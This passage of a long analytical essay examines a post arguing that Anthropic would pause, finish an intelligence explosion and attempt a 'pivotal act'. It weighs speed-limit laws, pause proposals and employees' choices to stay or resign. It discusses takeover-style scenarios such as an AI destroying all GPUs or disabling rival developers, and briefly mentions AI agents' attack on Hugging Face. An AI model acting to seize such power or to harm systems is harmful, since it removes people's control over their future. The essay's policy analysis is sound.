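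The spokesperson also said that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The old RSP required it to do so under stated conditions. The change affects what worried employees can do. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches of the RSP and a policy against retaliating for such reports. But an employee who thinks the company should stop can use that procedure only if continuing would break a rule, and the rewritten RSP dropped the clearest such rule.

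Employees would still have other ways to resist. The founders would need employees' votes to overrule the Trust and their work to train the next model, and some employees might resign, as Jacob Coxon did in September. None of this would help if both leaders and employees were wrong about where the limit was.

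## What would Anthropic do after the pause?

According to CA23, after the pause Anthropic would "finish the intelligence explosion" and "gamble on a pivotal act". Calling the last step a gamble is an objection to it, and people who worry about AI have argued over such gambles for about a decade.

If Anthropic plans to give up its lead by pausing, it also needs a plan for what comes afterwards, because the pause can fix only its own systems. Suppose the research goes perfectly and everything Anthropic builds afterwards is safe. Its rivals catch up during the pause, and over the next few years nine other developers build systems just as strong. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^9, or about 63%. Anthropic could publish its safety method, but that wouldn't help if a developer rejected it as too slow or too expensive.

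### Why finish the explosion?

The AI that Anthropic has during the pause is weak enough for the company to control, so it may also be too weak to stop others from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and that an AI could carry out while still weak enough to be safe by default. If he is right, Anthropic would have to build a far stronger AI after the pause before it could act, and building it is probably the most dangerous part of the plan. But if Drake Thomas is right that moderately powerful AI might be enough, Anthropic could avoid most of the intelligence explosion.

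The plan also assumes that there will be an explosion to finish. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

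Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that Anthropic's figures on automation imply that an explosion is close. Many software companies shipped products only moderately faster once AI began to write nearly all their code, and it is unclear how much their users gained. Narayanan expects the same in AI research. AI would take over every task that people can specify, but people would remain the bottleneck because they would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

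If Narayanan is right, Anthropic would be safer but couldn't carry out the plan. With steady progress, a company one month ahead has AI only one month better than its rivals', which is nowhere near enough to stop them. A pivotal act needs a huge gap in capability, and only an intelligence explosion could produce one from such a small lead.

### How else could it end?

Anthropic could rely on the defensive uses of AI that Amodei hopes for. If defences stopped four out of five disasters, each of the nine developers' chance of causing a catastrophe would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of avoiding one would rise from 63% to 91%. A pivotal act that stopped all nine would then be better only if its own risk of catastrophe was below about 9%. If defences stopped only one disaster in five, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 69%, and the act would be better if its risk was below about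 31%.

These figures are invented, but they show how much the case for a pivotal act depends on pessimism about defence. That pessimism is easier to justify for some threats than for others. AI can find flaws in software for people to repair, though there are a lot of them. Amodei said the delay to Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems alone. An engineered disease would be harder to stop, because somebody would have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

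Anthropic could instead act with a government. The US government could stop American rivals by passing and enforcing a law, without superhuman AI. Stopping foreign developers would still require sabotage, threats or a deal. An American attack on Chinese data centres could start a war whether or not a company's AI had planned the attack.

The remaining candidate is an agreement that would remove the need for anyone to win the race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose one led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Much of the proposal is about verification, because the parties wouldn't trust each other.

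Nobody could negotiate it in a one-month pause, so the work has to start long before Anthropic's lead runs out. So far there is little to build on. In a footnote to Part 2, Amodei applauds the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Patel writes that the US should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence will need a global treaty. That advice is awkward for Anthropic, which also wants tight controls on the chips China can buy.

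If talks failed and China kept racing, Lifland would have American developers go as slowly as they could without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down. This plan would still use up a lead, but the lead would be America's, which is several times longer than Anthropic's.

### Where the pivotal act comes from

Yudkowsky introduced the term in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a website explaining AI alignment and other subjects. "Pivotal" described events that would still make a large difference a billion years later. Getting an AI to want everything that people want looked impossibly hard, so Yudkowsky suggested the more modest goal of an AI that could safely do one large task. The task would have to give people enough time to solve the rest of the problem.

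Yudkowsky's usual example in 2022 was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He didn't recommend doing this, and used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. The effect would be hard to sustain because factories can make new chips, so somebody would have to keep destroying them or keep control of the factories. An act that delayed AI development for a few years would still need an institution to take over afterwards.

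In April 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a company intends to shut down everyone else's AI projects by force, other companies and governments have good reason to treat it as a threat. They may race harder, hide their work or try to sabotage the company. A government that expects to lose its data centres in three months has a reason to attack before then. The plan also damages trust inside the company, because employees have to wonder which of their colleagues will control the AI and what else they might do with it.

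Critch also disputed the claim that only a small group with powerful AI could prevent disaster. As AI improves, developers can demonstrate its dangers, which should make it easier to persuade governments to regulate it. Critch later wrote about "pivotal processes", in which many institutions bring about the same result over time without one group forcing it on everyone.

A company that has publicly committed never to attack should frighten its rivals less than one that has left the question open. One possible reply is that rivals respond to what a company can do, whatever it says it intends. If Anthropic were months ahead in an intelligence explosion, China would be frightened even if Anthropic had sworn never to attack. This is partly right, but intentions matter too. Britain, for example, doesn't build defences against France's nuclear weapons.

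A better reply is that governments may react too slowly. The summer of 2026 was a fair test of Critch's hope, since OpenAI's agents had given the world a vivid demonstration. The leading American companies signed the White House Accord within ten weeks of OpenAI disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. That is fast for a government, which suggests that Critch was right about demonstrations. But the commitments were voluntary, and ten weeks is more than twice the lead CA23 expects Anthropic to have. A government that needs that long to get promises won't act in time to help a company in the last month of a race.

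Yudkowsky has since turned to policy as well. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the present understanding of it. It says people can still avert catastrophe through "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". A company planning a pivotal act therefore can't expect support from Yudkowsky, who came up with the idea, because the act requires an aligned AI and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build one.

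### Does Anthropic intend one?

The best evidence for CA23 is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay in which Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would try to get a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by scaling up quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to join than to resist.

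This is much like a pivotal act, since it requires a race, a temporary lead and an advantage decisive enough to change what everyone else can do. But states would use the advantage to bargain, whereas the standard pivotal act is something an AI developer does to everyone else. Amodei's thinking seems fairly stable. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a summary of his June 2026 policy essay, says he still wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate on AI development, access to chips, safety standards and defensive uses of AI.

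Amodei opposes drastic action by small groups in his other writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticizes the attitude that "no action is too extreme" when humanity's fate is at stake, because in practice it leads to a backlash. He wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", partly because they would be coercing people who doubt the risks and might be right. He allows for "much more significant action" if the evidence of danger becomes stronger, but he means rules that governments would make, not action by Anthropic alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he warns that AI is becoming so powerful so quickly that dangerous actors could use it for "a surprise seizure of power".

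These essays are weak evidence, because a company secretly planning a pivotal act would publish them too. Claude's constitution is better evidence. In it, Anthropic says one of the worst possible outcomes would be for a group of people to "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power" with AI's help, and it counts the company and its own staff among the groups that might do so. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

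Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, and the better that training works, the less useful Claude is for a pivotal act that Anthropic carries out alone. It would be strange for a company to train its main tool to refuse the most important job it had in mind. But the constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company could train a special one for internal use. And because the promise is qualified by the words "illegitimately" and "non-collaboratively", it doesn't rule out an act that a government had approved.

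The evidence is mostly against CA23 if the pivotal act means Anthropic disabling its rivals on its own authority. CA23 is much closer to what Amodei has proposed if the act could be a group of democracies using Anthropic's AI to gain a decisive advantage. Neither the essays nor the constitution covers the case that matters most to CA23's plan, in which Anthropic's lead has run out, no government has acted, and a careless rival is a week from superintelligence. Anthropic may not have decided what it would do then.

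### The speed limit

Amodei's proposal of 30 November concerns the step before the pivotal act. He describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code or make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

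Amodei wants a law that falls between these extremes. It would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

In the earlier example of an explosion, the generations took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, so all of them fitted into 24 months. If all capability research stopped for two months after each generation, ten generations would take about 42 months. More importantly, even the later generations would arrive at least two months apart, so people would have some time to study each one.

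In practice, research would continue with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of the intelligence explosion. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37. The 60-day wait therefore provides about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped in September that pacing would provide an extra year or two.

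Companies could also weaken the limit by improving their research models in many small steps, so that no model is "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait would apply to every such improvement. Lifland recommends a longer wait and is more optimistic than Amodei about capping the computing power companies use for AI research.

One attraction of the proposal is that people can support it without expecting an intelligence explosion. Narayanan doesn't think one is close, but says "full RSI" is where people could lose influence over the process. Narayanan considers a closed loop of AI building AI a more important and more practical target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power or harm.

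When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October, Cimino said it left out some ideas partly because those in Amodei's pacing essay were so recent that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, since a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. According to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), the state's attorney general and a state senator have introduced their own bill, which includes AI "speed limits".

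Amodei's request for such a law counts against CA23's reading, but not decisively, because the law would slow Anthropic's American rivals too. In a September passage that rahulxyz quotes, Amodei wrote that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Despite the "if at all", Anthropic hasn't acted as though it might give up self-improvement. It adopted the 14-day wait "as an experiment" and can end it whenever it likes.

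How Anthropic uses models it has already trained is better evidence. The Straits Times reports that the company has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. If the delay kept the model out of capability research, Anthropic gave up the advantage that a company racing through an intelligence explosion would want most.

### Who may decide for everyone?

A pivotal act would decide the future of people who had no say in it, including those who thought the danger was imaginary. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same problem with a much milder proposal, Amodei's September plan for slowing down. Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public, and Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and will change if they hinder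 the company.

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them. Pay is also a problem, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

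Amodei's November proposals address part of this. Every frontier company would have to have evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training and internal use as well as public releases. The proposals don't resolve the problem of pay or Karpf's more general complaint that the industry is writing its own rules. Lifland sees many "huge problems" with letting the government block models, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work on the public's behalf.

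It is far more doubtful that Anthropic should disable everyone else's industry than that it should set the pace for its own. Voters can replace a government that regulates badly, and courts can overturn its decisions. But a successful pivotal act would be very hard to reverse, because it has to hold against people who want to reverse it.

An emergency can justify acting without a vote, as when someone stops a stranger from releasing a deadly virus, but this defence is weaker for AI. Almost anyone who saw the virus would agree about the danger, and the person who stops the stranger doesn't go on to control every laboratory in the world. Experts disagree wildly about the risk from AI, and somebody would have to keep enforcing the result for years.

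Handing the decision to the US government would help because it is elected, though only by Americans. It would also create a danger Amodei described in June, that a government could use a fully automated drone army to entrench itself in power. A government with AI strong enough to stop every developer on Earth could also entrench itself. An agreement between the United States and China would involve more of the world, but the two countries have only about a fifth of its people. Other countries would have more reason to accept it if they could join, send inspectors and help decide when development should resume.

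Companies that keep developing AI are also deciding for everyone. Hubinger estimates the risk of extinction at above 10%, and the public never agreed to take that risk. Anyone who objects to a pivotal act because nobody authorized it has the same reason to object to the race leading up to it.

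## What does the post recommend, and what do others answer?

The essay ends with advice for Anthropic and for its individual employees. CA23's opening gives the standard for that advice, which is to improve "Anthropic's expected impact on the world", but not the advice itself. Expected impact is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. By that standard, a dangerous course can still be the right one if the alternatives are worse, so a critic can call Anthropic's plan deeply flawed without wanting the company to close.

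Advising the company and its staff separately makes sense because the right answers can differ. Anthropic's leaders can decide to stop training new models, while an engineer can only decide whether to help train them. An engineer who thinks the company should stop, but knows it won't, might still do more good by staying.

People worried about AI had been arguing about both choices for a month when CA23 posted. Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA*. The answers below come from that argument and from reactions to Amodei's Part 2, not from replies to CA23.

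### Should Anthropic stop alone?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's strict definition of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Under this definition, careful companies should stop alone, and their worried employees should also quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is morally better than its competitors. A worried country should likewise ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to keep racing.

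As Mowshowitz summarizes the essay, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for someone who holds some mix of four beliefs: alignment is nearly hopeless, at least in a race; racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever its consequences; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Alexander also thinks SURA makes even a global pause less likely.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance therefore lies in the fallback. Both of them regard this as Alexander's strongest point. But Mowshowitz doubts that asking companies to stop damages the fallback much. Extreme versions of SURA might damage it, but reasonable ones probably help, though Mowshowitz isn't sure. For example, if Anthropic's researchers are ready to leave when safety slips, its leaders have a reason to take safety seriously, which is useful whether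 there is a treaty or a race.

Mowshowitz also separates what the world should do from what one person or group should do. The world needs to prepare both for a global pause and for the failure to get one, but a group can campaign only for a treaty and leave the fallback to others, as long as enough others work on it. Alexander complains that newer members of the community don't know the fallback work exists.

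Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, defends Alexander on economic grounds. Decker, an economics blogger, thinks AI companies can reduce the risk by spending more on monitoring during training, or by delaying whenever a situation looks risky, but only if they have some market power and a lead over at least the stragglers. If the leaders paused now, the stragglers would catch up and companies would take more risks. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that the views in it are independent.

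Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. If that is right, a pause of a few months in 2026 wouldn't give a careless company time to build anything fatal. The damage would come later, and only if Anthropic never regained its position.

Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a strawman and says Alexander admits as much deep into the essay. Irving prefers a pause in which Anthropic resumes training if nobody follows, so it doesn't abandon the field. A treaty would need a definition of frontier training that covered every developer, and the parties would fight over the wording. Anthropic could define its own pause by naming the training runs it was stopping and the teams it was moving, then work with other companies and countries to tighten the definition. Irving's reply scored 438 on LessWrong, nearly twice the score of Alexander's essay.

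The weak point is whether other companies would follow. After Anthropic set out its terms for a joint pause in June, a LessWrong user proposed that the company stop capability work for about three months, let outsiders verify this, and ask its rivals to join. The user noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both suggested they would stop if others did. Sceptics answered that Anthropic could do this only once, and that it would work better when researchers at more companies were worried. They also thought the delay of Mythos had sent a clear signal because the danger was specific and easy to understand, and that a pause over something vaguer might not send one if work then restarted with little achieved.

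Some of what the sceptics were waiting for has since happened. Many employees of AI companies have signed the letter on pacing, and OpenAI has paused some of its own training twice. This makes a limited pause more promising than it was in June. But OpenAI paused after accidents of its own, so those pauses don't show that it would stop because Anthropic had.

### An argument any company can make

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's fallback on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares it with an American entrepreneur's "openly domineering and jingoistic" plan for AI. Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the danger of powerful AI is the reason for the good side to build it first.

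Vitalik uses one of Alexander's own ideas against the plan. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Racing also looks symmetric, since chips and money speed up a careless company as much as a careful one, and the careless company may sincerely think it is the careful one. Vitalik suggests that both sides in an ordinary conflict may have good reason to believe they are right, in which case a side that shows no mercy because it feels sure of its cause can do as much harm as a selfish one.

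*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Vitalik. Alexander still prefers a global pause, or failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment, but accepts that those companies might not agree to one. Alexander also offers analogies for a position that Pace describes as supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction. Pace admires Alexander's earlier writing but feels "deep distaste" for this position and thinks there are better analogies.

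Vitalik is right that the two plans start with the same reasoning and, for now, require the same behaviour. The difference is that Alexander's careful companies, if they win, use their lead to stop and work on safety before they release anything. The moral difference therefore depends entirely on a promise that nobody can check until the last few months of the race. A company could make the promise more believable by accepting limits that a careless rival would refuse, such as evaluators it can't dismiss or a law that lets the government halt its training. Such limits would be closer to what Alexander meant by an asymmetric weapon.

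### What is the bet worth?

Someone who wants Anthropic to keep racing is betting that it would handle superintelligence better than its rivals. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley uses an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic finishes first and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of finishing first, racing raises the chance of a good outcome by 8 percentage points, minus whatever harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race.

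RogerDearnaley's 80% roughly matches the 15–25% risk of catastrophe that Amodei has repeatedly given, according to the same comment. Another commenter, Afterimage, guesses that Amodei thinks the risk is much lower, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first with him in charge. If so, Amodei must think a rival's victory would be much more dangerous. For example, if the overall risk is 25%, and Anthropic has a 40% chance of winning with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does, then the risk if a rival wins is about 41% (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 41% = 25%).

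The table gives the value of the bet for several sets of beliefs. In each case, Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first.

| Beliefs | Good outcome if Anthropic is first | Good outcome if a rival is first | Value of Anthropic racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RogerDearnaley's figures | 80% | 60% | 8 points |
| Afterimage's guess, with an overall risk of 15% | 99% | 76% | 9 points |
| Afterimage's guess, with an overall risk of 25% | 99% | 59% | 16 points |
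| All the companies are equally safe | 70% | 70% | None |

The more Anthropic's leaders trust themselves over their rivals, the more acceleration they can justify. That is worrying, because people are poor judges of their own trustworthiness, and OpenAI can reason the same way. Suppose each company thinks it is the safer one and that its racing raises everyone's chances of a good outcome by 8 points, so it accepts an acceleration that lowers them by 5. Both race, and the acceleration lowers everyone's chances by 10 points in total. If the two companies are equally safe, no benefit offsets that loss.

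The bet also includes only two choices, racing and leaving. Suppose a worldwide slowdown would give a 90% chance of a good outcome, and that there will be no slowdown if Anthropic simply races. With RogerDearnaley's figures, racing then gives a 68% chance. Stopping for good gives 60% without a slowdown, so it is better only if it makes a slowdown at least 27% likely, which is a lot to expect from one company's decision.

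A limited pause can be worthwhile even with a much lower chance of leading to the slowdown. Suppose it delays Anthropic enough to lower its chance of being first from 40% to 30%. If nobody follows, the chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%, only two percentage points lower than with racing. The pause is then worthwhile if its chance of leading to the slowdown is more than about 8%. The inputs are made up, but the calculation is a good reason to take Irving's proposal more seriously than the version of SURA that Alexander attacks.

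A single probability of a "good outcome" also leaves out how bad the other outcomes are. Mowshowitz points out that there are more than two outcomes. Human extinction and a century-long dictatorship would both count as bad, although people might recover from the dictatorship. If Anthropic's victory mainly made misuse less likely and its acceleration of AI mainly made extinction more likely, racing could raise the chance of a good outcome and still be a bad bet.

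Some people reject this kind of calculation. They hold that helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, just as most people think it wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Mowshowitz doesn't generally reason this way, but building such a thing does seem wrong in itself to him, and he thinks anyone who does it needs "a damn good reason". Eight percentage points might be such a reason if the estimate were solid.

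### Changing the circumstances

Nate Soares (So8res), the president of MIRI, thinks that if the leaders of AI companies defend themselves by saying they can't stop AI development, as they do, they have a duty to do everything in their power to stop it or slow it down. Anthropic could meet this demand while it kept training models. Soares isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than others, or whether being paid billions of dollars for it changes the answer.

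So8res's example of Anthropic falling short is the September television interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. A chief executive who wanted to change the circumstances could have used the direct question and large audience to explain why governments should act.

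LessWrong users have argued about what a better answer would be. One sees a huge difference between an AI company saying that the risk is high and that company asking the government to shut down all AI companies, including itself. This user has heard elected officials remark that the companies don't ask for this. Another user doubted that a few safety researchers could make a difference by saying it, since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, already says such things and the companies' chief executives don't. If that's right, what Amodei says matters even more.

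Eleven days after So8res's essay, Amodei partly met the demand by asking for a law that would slow Anthropic along with its competitors. But he also called stopping AI development undesirable, so he still hasn't said that Anthropic would welcome a shutdown. So8res's standard doesn't obviously forbid Anthropic to keep racing while it asks for a slowdown, but it does require Anthropic to ask as forcefully as possible. Anthropic's draft federal bill was a poor effort by that measure.

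"Everything in your power" is also a hard standard to apply, because a company can always do more. Spending might be a better test than speeches. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Spending a thousandth of that, or $800 million, on ways to verify an AI treaty would address one of the company's own reasons for not expecting a joint pause soon.

| Proposal for Anthropic | What it does if rivals keep racing | Main difficulty |
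|---|---|---|
| SURA, as Alexander defines it | Stays stopped | A less careful company may finish first |
| Irving's limited pause | Resumes training | Rivals may ignore it, and it may work only once |
| So8res's duty to change the circumstances | Keeps pushing for a slowdown | Nobody can say when it has done enough |
| Alexander's fallback | Pauses at the end with other careful companies | Outsiders have to trust a promise about the last few months |

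Anthropic could combine several of these. It could pause for a month now and resume if nobody followed, while lobbying for a treaty and still trying to be ahead at the end. Each early pause would use up some of the lead that Alexander wants it to keep, but if that lead is under a month, Anthropic doesn't have much of it to lose.

### Joining, staying and leaving

Coxon's resignation is the best test so far of whether quitting raises awareness. Coxon left believing that an AI able to improve itself recursively might lead to human extinction. *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) describes how the resignation became a huge national story after the Hugging Face attack had made people nervous about AI. Yglesias himself, a political journalist who had followed the subject since 2021, "honestly didn't think much of" the resignation, and later blamed this on having heard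 such warnings for years.

This supports Mowshowitz's claim that quitting a major AI company while raising the alarm obviously works. The effect also depends heavily on timing. The same resignation in a quiet month might have interested only people who already agreed with it, and a tenth resignation will probably get less attention than the first.

Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, as Trent reported, but stayed. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, Hubinger would have quit as well. Yet Hubinger's reply probably made Coxon's resignation more effective, because it is much harder for a company to dismiss a departing researcher as disgruntled when the person in charge of alignment agrees. If Hubinger had left too, Anthropic would have needed someone else to run that work, perhaps someone less worried.

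Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, for Anthropic after almost seven years, and announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Carlsmith already knew the arguments for catastrophe as well as almost anyone, having led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it could go, and having written long reports on AIs that seek power and AIs that deceive their developers.

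The job itself is one argument for joining. Anthropic hired Carlsmith to help design Claude's character and constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that the constitution affects how Claude behaves, so if Anthropic will train Claude on such a document anyway, it matters who writes it. Since joining, Carlsmith has also argued publicly that AI development may need to slow down, which shows that an employee can say so and keep the job. The work helps Anthropic compete, because customers prefer a model they can trust, but it adds much less to the race than developing a better training method would.

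In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, researching how to train models to operate computers, and rising to lead a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed, and resigned partly for that reason around the end of August 2026.

Zarkesh still believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but thinks this is part of the problem. People who believe their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify safety compromises that help it stay there. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. The letter describes the same drift in Anthropic's strategy. The company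 was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

In RogerDearnaley's terms, the compromises reduce the 80%. Suppose each one lowers the chance of a good outcome under Anthropic by five percentage points. After the first, racing is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 points instead of 8, and after four it is worth nothing, because Anthropic is no safer than anyone else. If its staff still believe the chance is 80%, they will keep racing to protect an advantage that no longer exists.

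Zarkesh grew more convinced after leaving Anthropic, during hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and people at other AI companies. That could mean that Anthropic's employees are cut off from good criticism, or that someone who has just quit will mostly hear from people who agree with the decision. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, so there aren't many other accounts to compare with this one.

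More people may soon face the choice. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If worried people stop joining and those already there resign, Anthropic will have fewer employees who would insist on a pause. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees would refuse to train a model they thought was beyond control. If half of those 200 quit, the share falls from 20% to 11%, and the people who remain decide whether to train the next model. This is a serious drawback of SURA for anyone who expects the fallback to matter.

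The downside of quitting depends on which employees leave. An engineer who speeds up training contributes directly to the race every day, and staying can offset this only if there is a realistic chance of influencing a later decision to stop. An alignment researcher contributes less to the race and may be harder to replace with someone equally worried. So the advice to quit is more convincing for people in jobs like Zarkesh's than for those in jobs like Carlsmith's or Hubinger's, and SURA's refusal to distinguish between them is one of its weakest points.
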